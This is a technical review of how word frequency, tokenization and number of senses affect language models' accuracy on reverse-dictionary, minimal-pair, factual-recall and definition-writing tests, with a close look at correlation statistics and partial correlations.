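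The result also depends on which words the testers include. The same model's accuracy would have a ρ of 0.16 with frequency if they left out the most common band, and −0.16 if they left out the rarest. Three research groups could therefore test one model on three overlapping word lists and correctly report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect.

The WordNet results have a hump of this kind, so the average ρ of 0.14 combines a rise over most of the vocabulary with a fall among the most common words. This average must therefore understate the rise. Test sets that leave out the most common words, as Hill and colleagues' did, would tend to give a higher ρ for the same model.

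A table of accuracy by frequency band makes it easy to see when accuracy peaks in the middle bands. It takes little more space than a coefficient, and readers can use it to work out the expected accuracy on a word list with a different mix of common and rare words.

### Correlations between group averages

Some published rank correlations between frequency and accuracy are close to 1, far above any in the WordNet table. Usually the researchers sorted the items into bins by frequency, worked out the accuracy in each bin, and then calculated the correlation across bins instead of individual items.

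Calculating ρ across bins instead of individual items can make a very weak relation look perfect. If accuracy rises evenly across ten equal-sized frequency bins, from 45% in the rarest to 55% in the most common, the bins have the same order by accuracy as by frequency, so ρ across bins is exactly 1. Across individual items, ρ is only about 0.06, because a word's frequency hardly helps to predict whether the model will get it right. If accuracy rose from 5% to 95% instead, ρ would still be 1 across bins, but 0.57 across items.

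Casas and colleagues provide a real example of what grouping does, although with different measures. They ranked words from adults' conversations with children by frequency, divided them into groups of 100, and fitted a curve to the average number of senses in each group. The curve accounted for 87% of the variation between groups, and for 98% when the groups contained 500 words. For individual words, the rank correlation between frequency and number of senses was only 0.264. Larger groups average away more of the differences between words, so the fit improves even though the words are the same. The slope of the curve also changed with group size, which is one reason they decided to work with ungrouped words.

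A value near 1 therefore needs checking before it goes into a comparison. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) reports an average ρ of 1 between frequency and accuracy, but this was calculated across frequency bins. It means that accuracy rose from each bin to the next in practically every model, but doesn't show whether the rise was 2 points or 40. If a paper doesn't describe its calculation, the maximum possible ρ provides a quick check. With single right-or-wrong items and a finely graded property such as frequency, ρ can't be above 0.87, so figures like the 0.979 to 0.993 in White and Arase's work on FreqBLiMP cannot be correlations of that kind.

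Correlations across bins are useful for testing whether a trend is consistent, but a perfectly consistent trend can still be small. To judge its size, readers need the accuracies in the highest and lowest bins, or the correlation across items.

### Significance with 100,000 items

Researchers often report whether a correlation is statistically significant, meaning that a value that far from zero would rarely occur by chance if the two properties were unrelated. In very large tests almost every correlation is significant, because the standard error of ρ, its typical chance deviation from zero when there is no real relation, is about 1/√n for n items. With the 117,659 items in the WordNet test, the standard error is about 0.003.

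Any ρ above about 0.006 would therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For a model with 40% accuracy, a ρ of 0.006 means that a randomly chosen item the model gets right is more common than a randomly chosen item it gets wrong 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% if frequency made no difference. That relation would be real but of no practical importance. The smallest correlation Xu and colleagues found, 0.061 for number of senses with Pythia 6.9B, is about 20 standard errors from zero.

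A tiny probability can make a weak correlation look strong, even in smaller samples. Casas and colleagues found a ρ of −0.102 between a word's frequency in Wikipedia and its number of syllables. With 14,149 words, the probability of getting a correlation this strong by chance is below 10⁻³³. This is overwhelming evidence that common words tend to have fewer syllables, but the tendency is weak.

The standard error of 0.003 is also somewhat too small, because it was calculated as if all items were independent. Several items can share a word, and a model that does badly on one of the word's definitions may well do badly on the others. But even if the WordNet items were equivalent to only a tenth as many independent items, the standard error would still be below 0.01.

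More importantly, the standard error covers only chance variation in which words are in the test. The difference between Pythia 1.4B's 0.148 and Llama 2 13B's 0.121 is too large to be explained by that variation. However, a different set of 24 examples in the prompt might have changed both figures, and more test items would not make six models a better sample of language models in general.

Small tests, by contrast, can miss real correlations. The set by Hill and colleagues has 200 items, so a correlation measured on it has a standard error of about 0.07. A true correlation of 0.14 would be significant only about half the time, so a finding of "no significant effect of frequency" on such a set would be weak evidence that frequency has no effect.

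### Averages over several models

Xu and colleagues summarise their six models with one average ρ for each property. An average of 0.10 could come from six models at 0.10 or, more interestingly, from three at 0.30 and three at −0.10. In the WordNet test the individual values are close together, but the average still combines correlations whose ceilings range from 0.58 to 0.85, and it hides the fall in the rescaled frequency correlation from the weakest model to the strongest.

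The average ρ also doesn't show whether the models fail on the same words, since it could be identical whether six models all miss the same rare words or each misses different ones. Shared failures would suggest a cause in the words themselves, such as a poor definition or a lack of text about them, while differing failures would suggest differences in what each model happened to learn.

Researchers can also combine the models' results before correlating, by counting how many of the six models got each item right and then correlating that count with frequency. This usually gives a higher correlation, because failures peculiar to one model partly cancel out. If each model's scores had a correlation of 0.14 with frequency, and the scores of any two models correlated at 0.4, the combined score would have a correlation of about 0.20 with frequency. One paper could therefore report 0.14 and another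 0.20 for the same six sets of answers.

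## Why do models do worse on rare words, and by how much?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why language models do worse on rare words. A model has had fewer chances to learn a rare word, its tokenizer usually splits the word into more pieces, the word starts with a lower probability of being the model's answer, and any given fact about it appears less often in the training text. In small models with known training text, accuracy falls by 16 to 21 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest, and by about 30 points in tests of word meaning. No test of the frontier models of 2026 appears to sort its items by word frequency. The nearest equivalent compares facts from popular and obscure Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 85% of the facts it had stored from popular pages and 63% of those from obscure ones.

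### Early evidence

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compares open models' accuracy on simple arithmetic problems with how often the numbers occurred in the models' training text. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. Multiplication works the same way for every number, so a model that had learned the rule would not show such a gap.

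In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. The models had to decode messages in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

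These studies measured the frequency of numbers, of facts and of whole sentences, so their results need not share a cause.

### Fewer updates and fewer contexts

Each occurrence of a word in the training text slightly changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers. A rare word causes few of these updates. It also appears in few different contexts, so the model has learned little that it can use when the word appears in a new one.

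The most direct evidence comes from LongTail-Swap, a benchmark Algayres and colleagues built from models' own training text. They tested 16 small models, two of each of eight designs, with one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. The text came from BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters in childhood. The text includes Wikipedia articles, children's stories, subtitles and transcribed conversation.

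The researchers counted how often each noun and verb occurred in each corpus and sorted the words into bins by count. The lowest bin holds inflected forms that never occur, such as the plural of a noun that occurs only in the singular. The next holds words that occur once, and each later bin covers counts about twice as high, up to words with more than 512 occurrences. To avoid treating a rare form of a common word as a rare word, they dropped any word whose forms together occurred too often for its bin.

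A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a sentence for each word. The researchers then paired sentences and swapped the two words, so that *The cat is sleeping on the mat* and *The boat is sailing on the sea* became *The boat is sleeping on the mat* and *The cat is sailing on the sea*. A small model gets the item right if it gives the two original sentences a higher combined log-probability than the two swapped ones. Both pairs contain the same words, so a word's low probability can't decide the outcome. When the researchers scored ordinary pairs instead, the correlation between frequency and accuracy on grammatical agreement fell from 0.90 to −0.18 for the models with the smaller corpus.

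They also checked that the training text contained enough information to solve the meaning items. They took a sentence from the corpus that used the rare word, replaced that word with an invented one, *blick*, showed the sentence to Llama, and asked which of two test sentences used *blick* correctly. An item stayed in the test only if Llama succeeded with both words and in both orders. A small model that fails on such an item has missed something a stronger model could work out from a single sentence.

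The table shows how far accuracy fell from the bin of the most common words to the bin of the rarest. Chance is 50%, so a fall of 32 points is almost two-thirds of the range between chance and a perfect score.

| Task | Example of an error | Fall, 10 million words | Fall, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | *The boat is sleeping on the mat* | 0.319 | 0.291 |
| Word form | *He couldn't sleeping last night* | 0.199 | 0.175 |
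| Agreement | *The strategists analyzes* | 0.126 | 0.079 |
| Overall | | 0.208 | 0.163 |

Frequency matters most for meaning, because a model has to learn the meaning of each word separately. It matters least for agreement, where the same rule covers thousands of words and a model that recognises a plural ending can apply the rule to a noun that was rare in its training data.

The eight designs also differed more on rare words than on common ones. In the meaning task, the gap between the best and worst models was wider for words that occurred once than for the most common words, by a factor of 3.8 with the larger corpus and 1.4 with the smaller one. The only exception was the agreement task with the smaller corpus, where the gap for rare words was 0.90 times as wide. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since models that all do well on common words have little room to differ. Either way,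 a benchmark made up of common words can make two designs look nearly equal when one of them learns new words much better.

The number of occurrences doesn't fully determine how well a model learns a word. On the rarest words, models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, even when a word appeared equally often in both corpora. Relative frequency would predict that the models trained on less text would do better, because one occurrence is 0.1 per million words in the smaller corpus and only 0.01 in the larger. Algayres and colleagues suggest that more text helps a model learn the surrounding words better, so it learns more from each occurrence.

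Models also seem to encode rare words more weakly. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 models to define 429 rare words. The models had been compressed to run on home computers by storing each parameter less precisely. Under the strongest compression, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20–67% fewer correct definitions than before. In all eight small models that the researchers compared, the loss was greater for rare words than for 100 common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. One model had correctly defined *dirge* as a mournful song. After compression, it described the word as a misspelling of "dire" but still used it in sentences, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe".

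This experiment measures how easily models lose word meanings, not how well they learned them originally, and most models above 3 billion parameters lost little. Still, the results fit the idea that models store a word more securely the more often it appears in their training data.

### Splitting into more tokens

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, breaks most rare words into pieces that also occur in other words. White and Arase list this splitting among the ways rare words differ from common ones, along with the fact that they appear in fewer contexts. A model may have trouble working out a word's meaning from pieces that mean something else in other words, or nothing at all.

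Algayres and colleagues tested whether splitting words is generally harmful by training one model design with several tokenizers. Some kept words whole, some used a fixed set of 50,000 or 16,000 pieces, and one split everything into single letters. The single-letter model did best, which suggests that splitting is not generally harmful. Its overall LongTail-Swap score on the smaller corpus was 81.8%, compared with 76.7% for the model with 16,000 pieces and 72.0% for whole words.

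Unit size had opposite effects in different tasks, which the overall score doesn't show. Smaller units helped in the grammatical tasks, probably because they let the model treat endings such as *-s* and *-ed* separately from the rest of the word. Larger units were generally better in the meaning task, as the splitting explanation predicts.

Words that occurred only once were an exception. With the larger corpus, the whole-word model fell to chance on their meaning, while the models that split words stayed above chance. Pieces of a rare word can evidently carry useful information, as *post* did in *postnuptial*. With the smaller corpus, the whole-word model did better than chance on these words, so a model can learn something from a single occurrence. Algayres and colleagues think a model of fixed size forgets such words when it is trained on more text.

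Singh and colleagues also found little support for word splitting as the main cause. Models with larger tokenizer vocabularies split fewer words, but vocabulary size hardly predicted how many definitions a model would keep after compression (ρ = 0.12). The number of parameters predicted it much better (ρ = 0.72). Two versions of Qwen2.5 have the same vocabulary, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters lost 67% of its definitions and the one with 7 billion lost 4%.

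### A lower starting probability

A model may have learned a rare word perfectly well and still not produce it, because a more common word is also a plausible answer. This explanation treats naming a word as a weighing of two quantities: how probable the word is before the model reads the description (its prior probability), and how well the description fits it. For two candidate words,

odds of the rare word = (prior of rare word ÷ prior of common word) × (fit of rare word ÷ fit of common word)

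Suppose the common word is 100 times as frequent as the rare one, or two points higher on the Zipf scale, and the model's priors match these frequencies. If the description fits the rare word 50 times as well, the odds of the rare word against the common one are 50/100, or 1 to 2. A model that samples its answers would give the rare word a third of the time, but one that always picks the most probable answer would never give it, even though the model's estimate of fit favors the rare word 50 to 1.

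Tasks with a fixed procedure provide the clearest evidence, because a model can carry them out without special knowledge of the words. One of McCoy's tasks used Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the start of each word to the end and adds *-ay*. GPT-4 was right more often when the decoded sentence was probable, but the probability of the coded text made no detectable difference, so the effect came from producing the answer.

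In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. It did much better than earlier models overall, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

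Models can favour familiar answers even when the correct one is among the options. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. Replacing the wrong options with more or less famous ones changed accuracy greatly, although the questions stayed the same.

Xia and colleagues found that when models persistently fail to name an English word, such as *unilateralism*, they can usually pick it out in a multiple-choice test. Where the result of that test was clear, the models picked out about eleven such words for every one they did not. Some of these correct choices were probably informed guesses, because when the right word was missing from the options, models chose a wrong word that fitted the definition in 28–41% of cases.

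The more telling test was to give the model the word's first letter and let it try again. The correct letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with a retry without it, and a wrong letter lowered the rate. A first letter rules out most competing words, including the more common ones, so the result fits the prior-probability explanation. But the letter could also simply make the search easier, and Xia and colleagues say their controls can't separate retrieving a word from searching under a constraint.

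A rare word's low prior probability matters much less when the test compares sentences. White and Arase point out that a rare word can lower the probability of both sentences in a minimal pair and leave the model's preference unchanged. LongTail-Swap uses the same words on both sides of each comparison, so its drops in accuracy on rare words must have some other cause.

### Fewer statements of the needed fact

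A common word can still be hard if the fact being tested about it is rare, as with *takeaway* meaning a union's concession. A model needs to have seen the word linked to that meaning, and the word's overall frequency is a poor measure of how often that happened.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on a version of Wikipedia annotated with every mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". This let them count how often a question's subject and answer appeared in the same passage. Their 1-billion-parameter model got 7.4% of questions right overall, but 66% when the subject and answer often appeared together. Four other small open models got 9–15% right overall and 66–74% on questions of that kind.

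These gaps of almost 60 points are far larger than any in LongTail-Swap, but they are not directly comparable because guessing gets half the LongTail-Swap items right and hardly any of the factual questions. Answers that often appear with a subject may also be easier to guess.

Models also learned facts better from passages that named the subject than from passages that referred to it with a pronoun or a description. A model can therefore learn one fact better than another even when the training text states both equally often.

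### Familiar phrases

Combinations of words also vary in familiarity. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, measured this for two OLMo and two Pythia models, whose training text is public. They divided each test item into overlapping runs of seven tokens and looked up how often each run occurred in the model's training text. They scored each run from 1 to 10 by which tenth of the counts it fell into, and averaged these scores to get the item's popularity. For items with two options, they calculated how much more popular the right option was than the wrong one.

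They used eight tasks, none of which tests factual recall. Four need an understanding of situations or context, and the other four are grammatical tasks from BLiMP. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. PIQA is about everyday physical problems, COPA is about causes and effects, and WinoGrande is about what a pronoun refers to. The researchers compared accuracy on the more popular and less popular halves of the items instead of calculating a correlation. Accuracy was usually higher on the popular half, by up to 20% on PIQA. The difference was small on the grammatical tasks, and WinoGrande showed no clear trend.

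The popularity measure may partly explain the weak result for grammar. BLiMP's sentences are artificial, and few of their seven-token runs occur in the training text. Among the items that Pythia 6.9B got wrong only after rewording, average popularity before rewording was 5.9 for LAMBADA but 1.1 for determiner-noun agreement. Because nearly all the grammar items are at the bottom of the scale, any effect of popularity would be hard to detect.

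The researchers' second experiment avoided this problem by replacing nouns and verbs with WordNet synonyms, which were usually less common, and running the tests again. Accuracy fell on every task. The table gives the results for Pythia 6.9B. The last column shows what share of its original advantage over guessing the model lost. Guessing would score 50% on every task except LAMBADA, where it would score practically zero.

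| Task | Original accuracy | With synonyms | Points lost | Share of advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 67.1% | 48.9% | 18.2 | 27% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 62.6% | 12.6 | 50% |
| COPA | 80.0% | 58.0% | 22.0 | 73% |
| WinoGrande | 60.7% | 56.4% | 4.3 | 41% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 12.2 | 28% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 12.5 | 34% |
| Verbs and their objects | 81.2% | 70.8% | 10.4 | 33% |

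The table leaves out the fourth grammatical task, agreement of words like *himself*, because the paper gives two incompatible values for its original accuracy, 74% and 99%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues report each drop as a percentage of the original accuracy and conclude that accuracy falls less on grammatical tasks. In percentage points, though, PIQA and the two agreement tasks lose almost exactly the same amount. The conclusion is better supported when accuracy is measured relative to chance, because PIQA, COPA and WinoGrande each lose a larger share of their above-chance accuracy than any grammatical task in the table.

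Some of this loss has causes other than frequency. A synonym can be less natural in its new place, as when *explore that museum* becomes *search that museum*. Verbs with similar meanings may also take different objects, which could change the right answer in a grammatical item. In one LAMBADA example, the answer itself changes from *registration* to *enrollment*, so a model that gives the original word is now wrong. Another model classified about 95% of a sample of changed sentences as keeping their meaning, but that check doesn't cover how natural they sound.

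The models had apparently not just memorised the test items. Standard measures of memorisation, such as whether a model can complete an item from its first half, predicted which answers were correct no better than assuming every answer was correct.

### Frequency as a shortcut during training

In all these cases, low frequency makes a task harder. A model can also rely on frequency instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked whether France or Brazil is larger might choose France because "France" appears 212 million times in its training text and "Brazil" 67 million times.

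Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed this behaviour through the training of OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of comparison, including countries by area, films by release date and universities by endowment. They fitted a formula at each stage of training to predict the model's choices from which name had occurred more often so far, which came first in the question, and which was the right answer. They then removed each of these factors in turn to see how much worse the predictions became.

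The models first chose the more frequent name, then chose by position, for example always giving the name that came last. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to compare the actual sizes of countries after about 1 trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position.

A preference for frequent names could reflect real knowledge, because large countries tend to be mentioned more often. Chan and colleagues therefore also asked each question in reverse, for instance which country is *smaller*. At the earliest stage they could examine, the 32-billion-parameter model mostly chose the more frequent name in eight of the nine reversed tasks, where this usually gives the wrong answer. Choosing the more frequent name would also fail on some ordinary questions. *Knowing the Facts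 but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that in one set of comparisons between atoms, the more popular item was the larger one only 24% of the time.

To test whether the training text causes this behaviour, Chan and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch and varied the text. When all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase was much weaker and the models learned the real comparison sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but selecting text to balance the countries also changes its subject matter, and the researchers could not repeat the experiment with large models. Late in training, the small models trained on ordinary text still showed a trace of the shortcut, as they were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

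### How large is the effect in frontier models?

Tests of recent commercial models rank items by how well known their subject is, usually measured by Wikipedia page views or the number of entries in a database. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's preceding text. They counted it as recalled if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact's subject instead of its object.

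*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measures the accuracy of individual statements in GPT-5's longer answers about topics such as hurricanes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports how much GPT-5.4 recalled about a subject and how much of its output was correct.

| Model | Measure | Obscure subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
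| Gemini 3 Pro | Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Correct statements in long answers | 50–63% | 74–88% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision (correct share of output) | 75.7% | 79.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, but it had more trouble recalling the obscure ones. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap in recall between the two from 21 points to about 12.5. GPT-5.4 recalled less about obscure subjects, but its statements about them were nearly as accurate as its statements about popular ones. A test that scores only the statements a model makes could therefore miss most of the effect.

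Later models still have trouble with obscure facts that have several correct answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models rarely failed to recall any correct answer (2–3% of the time), but they gave a complete answer only about half the time. These figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from obscurity, because there is no matching set of well-known facts to compare them with.

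These results may not hold for single words, since an obscure person can have a name made of common words. But one finding by Calderon and colleagues applies directly to the reverse dictionary task. Models recalled facts less well when a question reversed the order in which the article had presented them. GPT-5 correctly answered 74% of reversed questions and 83% of direct ones. This disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Dictionaries give the word before the definition, so asking for a word from its definition is also a reversed question. A frontier model could therefore fail to name a rare word that it would define correctly or pick from a list.

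## Does having many senses make a word harder for a model?

Having many senses doesn't seem to make a word much harder for a model to name from a definition. Common words tend to have more senses, and a rough adjustment for word frequency removes most of the small positive correlation in the 2024 WordNet test. The number of senses matters more when a model has to list all of a word's meanings, because there are more to leave out. For a single test item, the frequency of the tested sense probably matters more than the number of other senses.

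### Two tests with opposite results

Xu and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly with a word's number of senses (average ρ = 0.08), whereas Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that it fell. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Most systems in the 2019 test gave each word a single fixed vector, computed in advance from Google News articles. The vector for *bank* has to cover both the riverside and the institution, so a description of either may not match it closely. This should be less of a problem for a large language model, which represents a word differently in different sentences.

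But having a single vector per word can't fully explain the effect, because accuracy also fell as the number of senses went up in SuperSense, an older system with separate vectors for a word's senses. SuperSense also did worse overall than a similar system with one vector per word. On the 200 descriptions by Hill and colleagues, its first ten suggestions included the right word 15% of the time, compared with 41% for the other system.

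The 2019 test's more lenient scoring could also matter. A model that gets only one attempt, as in the 2024 test, may tend to give a common word, which would favour words with many senses.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy for six groups of words, while Xu and colleagues calculated a single correlation coefficient, ρ. Of the 38,113 words in the 2019 test, 21,582 were in the group with the fewest senses and only 2,083 in the group with the most. When the groups are this uneven, ρ depends mainly on how the words with the fewest senses compare with all the others, so it could be positive even if accuracy dropped sharply in the group with the most senses.

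Neither study separated the number of senses from word frequency.

### Common words have more senses

Common words tend to have more senses, a pattern linguists call the meaning-frequency law. Zipf predicted that a word's number of meanings grows with the square root of its frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have ten times as many meanings. He derived this from two other regularities, without ever testing it directly: frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, and number of meanings to 1/√rank.

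The exact form of the law is uncertain. When Casas and colleagues grouped English words by frequency rank, the exponent for number of meanings depended on the group size. It was about 0.30 for groups of 100 and 0.38 for groups of 500, and it matched Zipf's 0.5 only for groups of 1,000, the size Zipf had used.

The rank correlations between frequency and number of senses do not depend on such groups. They cover words that adults used in recorded conversations with children, with frequency measured once in Wikipedia and once in the conversations themselves:

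| Language | ρ with frequency in Wikipedia | ρ with frequency in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.422 | 0.264 |
| Dutch | 0.395 | 0.190 |
| Spanish | 0.359 | 0.152 |

The correlation is positive in all six cases but much weaker for conversation. One likely reason is that more pairs of words tie when the frequencies come from conversation (21% in English, compared with 14% for Wikipedia). Another may be that parents talking to small children use only some of the meanings in a dictionary. Casas and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every sense in WordNet, whether or not anyone used it in the recordings.

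Segonne and Mickus (2023), in *Definition Modeling*, used different sources and found a similar correlation (ρ = 0.406) between the number of definitions a word has in Wiktionary and how often it occurs in 5 million web documents.

### Holding frequency constant

A partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related after removing what a third variable accounts for. One way to calculate it is to fit a straight line predicting accuracy from frequency and another predicting number of senses from frequency, then correlate the prediction errors. The partial correlation is positive if words with more senses than their frequency predicts also tend to have higher accuracy than their frequency predicts.

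The same result comes from a formula that needs only the three ordinary correlations. With *a* for accuracy, *s* for number of senses and *f* for frequency, it is

partial correlation of a and s = (r_as − r_af × r_sf) ÷ √((1 − r_af²) × (1 − r_sf²))

The formula also works with Spearman's ρ. Xu and colleagues report 0.08 for senses and 0.14 for frequency, but not the correlation between the two. Borrowing 0.406 from Segonne and Mickus gives:

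- numerator: 0.08 − 0.14 × 0.406 = 0.023
- denominator: √((1 − 0.0196) × (1 − 0.165)) = 0.905
- partial correlation: 0.023 ÷ 0.905 = 0.026, or about 0.03

Controlling for word frequency removes about two-thirds of the correlation with number of senses, while controlling for number of senses lowers the correlation with frequency only from 0.14 to 0.12.

The result depends on the borrowed correlation between senses and frequency. With the 0.264 from English conversation, the partial correlation would be about 0.05. It would reach zero if the borrowed correlation were 0.57 (0.08 ÷ 0.14). Above that, it would be negative, meaning that words with more senses were harder than other words of the same frequency. The result also differs between models. With 0.406, the partial correlation is nearly zero for the two Pythia models but about 0.05 for Llama 2 7B.

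This is only an illustration, because the 0.08 and 0.14 are averages over WordNet items, while the 0.406 comes from Wiktionary and web text. A proper calculation would need the frequency, number of senses and score of every item in a single test.

Even then, a partial correlation could mislead. It assumes a straight-line relation between frequency and accuracy, but accuracy in the WordNet test dropped among the most common words. Those words also have the most senses, so a drop with some other cause could look like an effect of having many senses. And if general word frequency is a poor guide to how often a word appeared in a model's training data, the adjustment removes too little, and part of the remaining 0.03 may be due to exposure.

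A word with many meanings can be used in more situations, so its meanings may be part of the reason it is common. If so, holding frequency constant would also remove the real effect that number of senses has through frequency.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing comparable words. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) studied BERT, an early language model, using sets of words balanced for frequency and part of speech. They found that BERT's internal vectors reflect how many senses a word has. The vectors of single-sense words varied less from sentence to sentence than those of words with several senses, even when every sentence used the word in the same sense. The experiment did not test whether having more senses makes a word harder for the model.

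### Definitions for learners of Japanese

*Towards Automated Lexicography* makes the most direct attempt to separate the two properties. It tested how well models write dictionary definitions. The researchers gave four models a Japanese word with its part of speech and, where needed, its pronunciation, and asked for a simple definition of each sense. GPT-5.5 then compared the results with reference definitions that a professional lexicographer had reviewed. GPT-5.5 agreed with human judges slightly better than they agreed with one another, but it was also one of the four models tested.

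Each word received four scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged into an overall score. Precision is the share of the model's definitions that match a sense in the reference. Recall is the share of reference senses that the model covered. The other two measure whether the definitions are clearly distinct from one another and whether they follow the style guidelines.

The meaning-frequency law holds in this dataset too, with the least common words averaging 1.27 senses and the most common 2.47. Verbs were also more likely than nouns to have more than one sense (58% compared with 28%).

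The researchers used a regression to predict the scores of 249 words from three properties at once: the logarithm of a word's frequency, whether it had more than one sense, and its part of speech. They then measured how much less of the variation in scores the regression explained when they left one property out. This "unique share" is never negative, so only the sign of the regression coefficient shows the direction of an effect.

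The table shows the ordinary correlations (Pearson's r) with the overall score, followed by the unique shares.

| Model | r, frequency | r, polysemy | Unique share, frequency | Unique share, polysemy | Unique share, part of speech | Unique share of polysemy in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.298 | −0.194 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.278 | −0.003 | 8.0% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
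| Qwen3.6-27B | −0.148 | −0.075 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 20.7% |
| Swallow 70B | −0.033 | −0.295 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 12.3% | 22.4% |

Polysemy most clearly affects recall, which it lowers substantially for every model except GPT-5.5. Part of this drop follows from the task, because a model that writes one good definition gets full recall on a word with one sense but only 25% on a word with four. Polysemy can therefore lower recall even if each sense is just as easy for the model.

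GPT-5.5 largely avoided this problem by writing more definitions. It averaged 2.6 per word, compared with 1.7 in the reference, and its recall was 98.6%. But the extra definitions lowered its precision to 85.0%, compared with 90.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made its definitions overlap more.

GPT-5.5 is also a real example of frequency hiding an effect of polysemy. The ordinary correlation between its overall score and polysemy is almost zero, but polysemy still has a small, statistically significant unique share. GPT-5.5 did worse on common words, which tend to be polysemous, so it should have scored lower on polysemous words for that reason alone. It didn't, which suggests that something about polysemy offset the disadvantage. For example, if frequency and polysemy had a correlation of 0.3, the partial correlation between polysemy and the score would be about +0.09, ignoring part of speech.

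GPT-5.5 probably did slightly better on polysemous words than on single-sense words of the same frequency. This may be because it tends to write extra definitions, which are more likely to repeat each other when a word has only one sense. In a regression that controlled for frequency and part of speech, its definitions were more distinct for polysemous words.

Three of the four models wrote significantly worse definitions for more common words, the opposite of the average trend in the WordNet test. The choice of words may explain this. They all occurred between 320 and 100,000 times in a corpus of 104.3 million words (Zipf values from about 3.5 to 6), so the list has no really rare words. It also includes many of the very common words that were hard to name in the WordNet test.

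Together, the three properties explain only 5–21% of the variation in overall scores, so most of the difference between words has other causes.

Results also depend on how researchers score the definitions. Segonne and Mickus trained an older model to write definitions and found that its scores did not correlate with a word's frequency or number of definitions. But their main measure, BLEU, compares a definition's wording with that of a reference definition, and it correlated only weakly with human ratings of factual accuracy (ρ = 0.28).

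Their model could also work out the meanings of many rare words from their parts, such as "a small flag" for *flaglet*. When the researchers trained it without showing it the word being defined, its scores dropped by about 40–55% and it did worst on the rarest words. These parts had apparently hidden an effect of word frequency, so the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that the number of senses doesn't matter either.

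### Rare senses of common words

A word's number of senses doesn't indicate which sense an item tests. *Takeaway* is a familiar word, but the system by Zhang and colleagues could not find it from a definition about a union's concession. Neither *take* nor *away* was related to the words in that definition, and the system's database of basic units of meaning had no entry for this sense. An item testing the food sense would have had the same word frequency and number of senses.

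Suppose a word occurs 10,000 times in a training corpus, 9,990 times in its main sense and 10 times in another. A second word has only one sense and occurs 200 times. The first word is 50 times as common, but the second word's meaning occurs 20 times as often as the first word's rare one.

This uneven use is normal. Garí Soler and Apidianaki took random sentences for polysemous words from a corpus in which people had labelled the senses. On average, 71% of a word's sentences used its most common sense.

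The source of the items therefore affects how hard polysemous words appear. A test with one item per dictionary definition, like the WordNet run, includes many rare senses, while a test with sentences from ordinary text contains mostly main senses. The same model could score poorly on polysemous words in the first test and well on them in the second.

### What dictionaries count as a sense

The number of senses listed for a word also varies between dictionaries. For *money*, the *Cambridge Learner's Dictionary* gives a single definition, coins or banknotes for buying things, while the *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* gives several, including one for what people earn by working. *Towards Automated Lexicography* allows for this by letting one definition match several senses in the reference, or several definitions match one sense, but a simple count of senses doesn't account for these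 differences.

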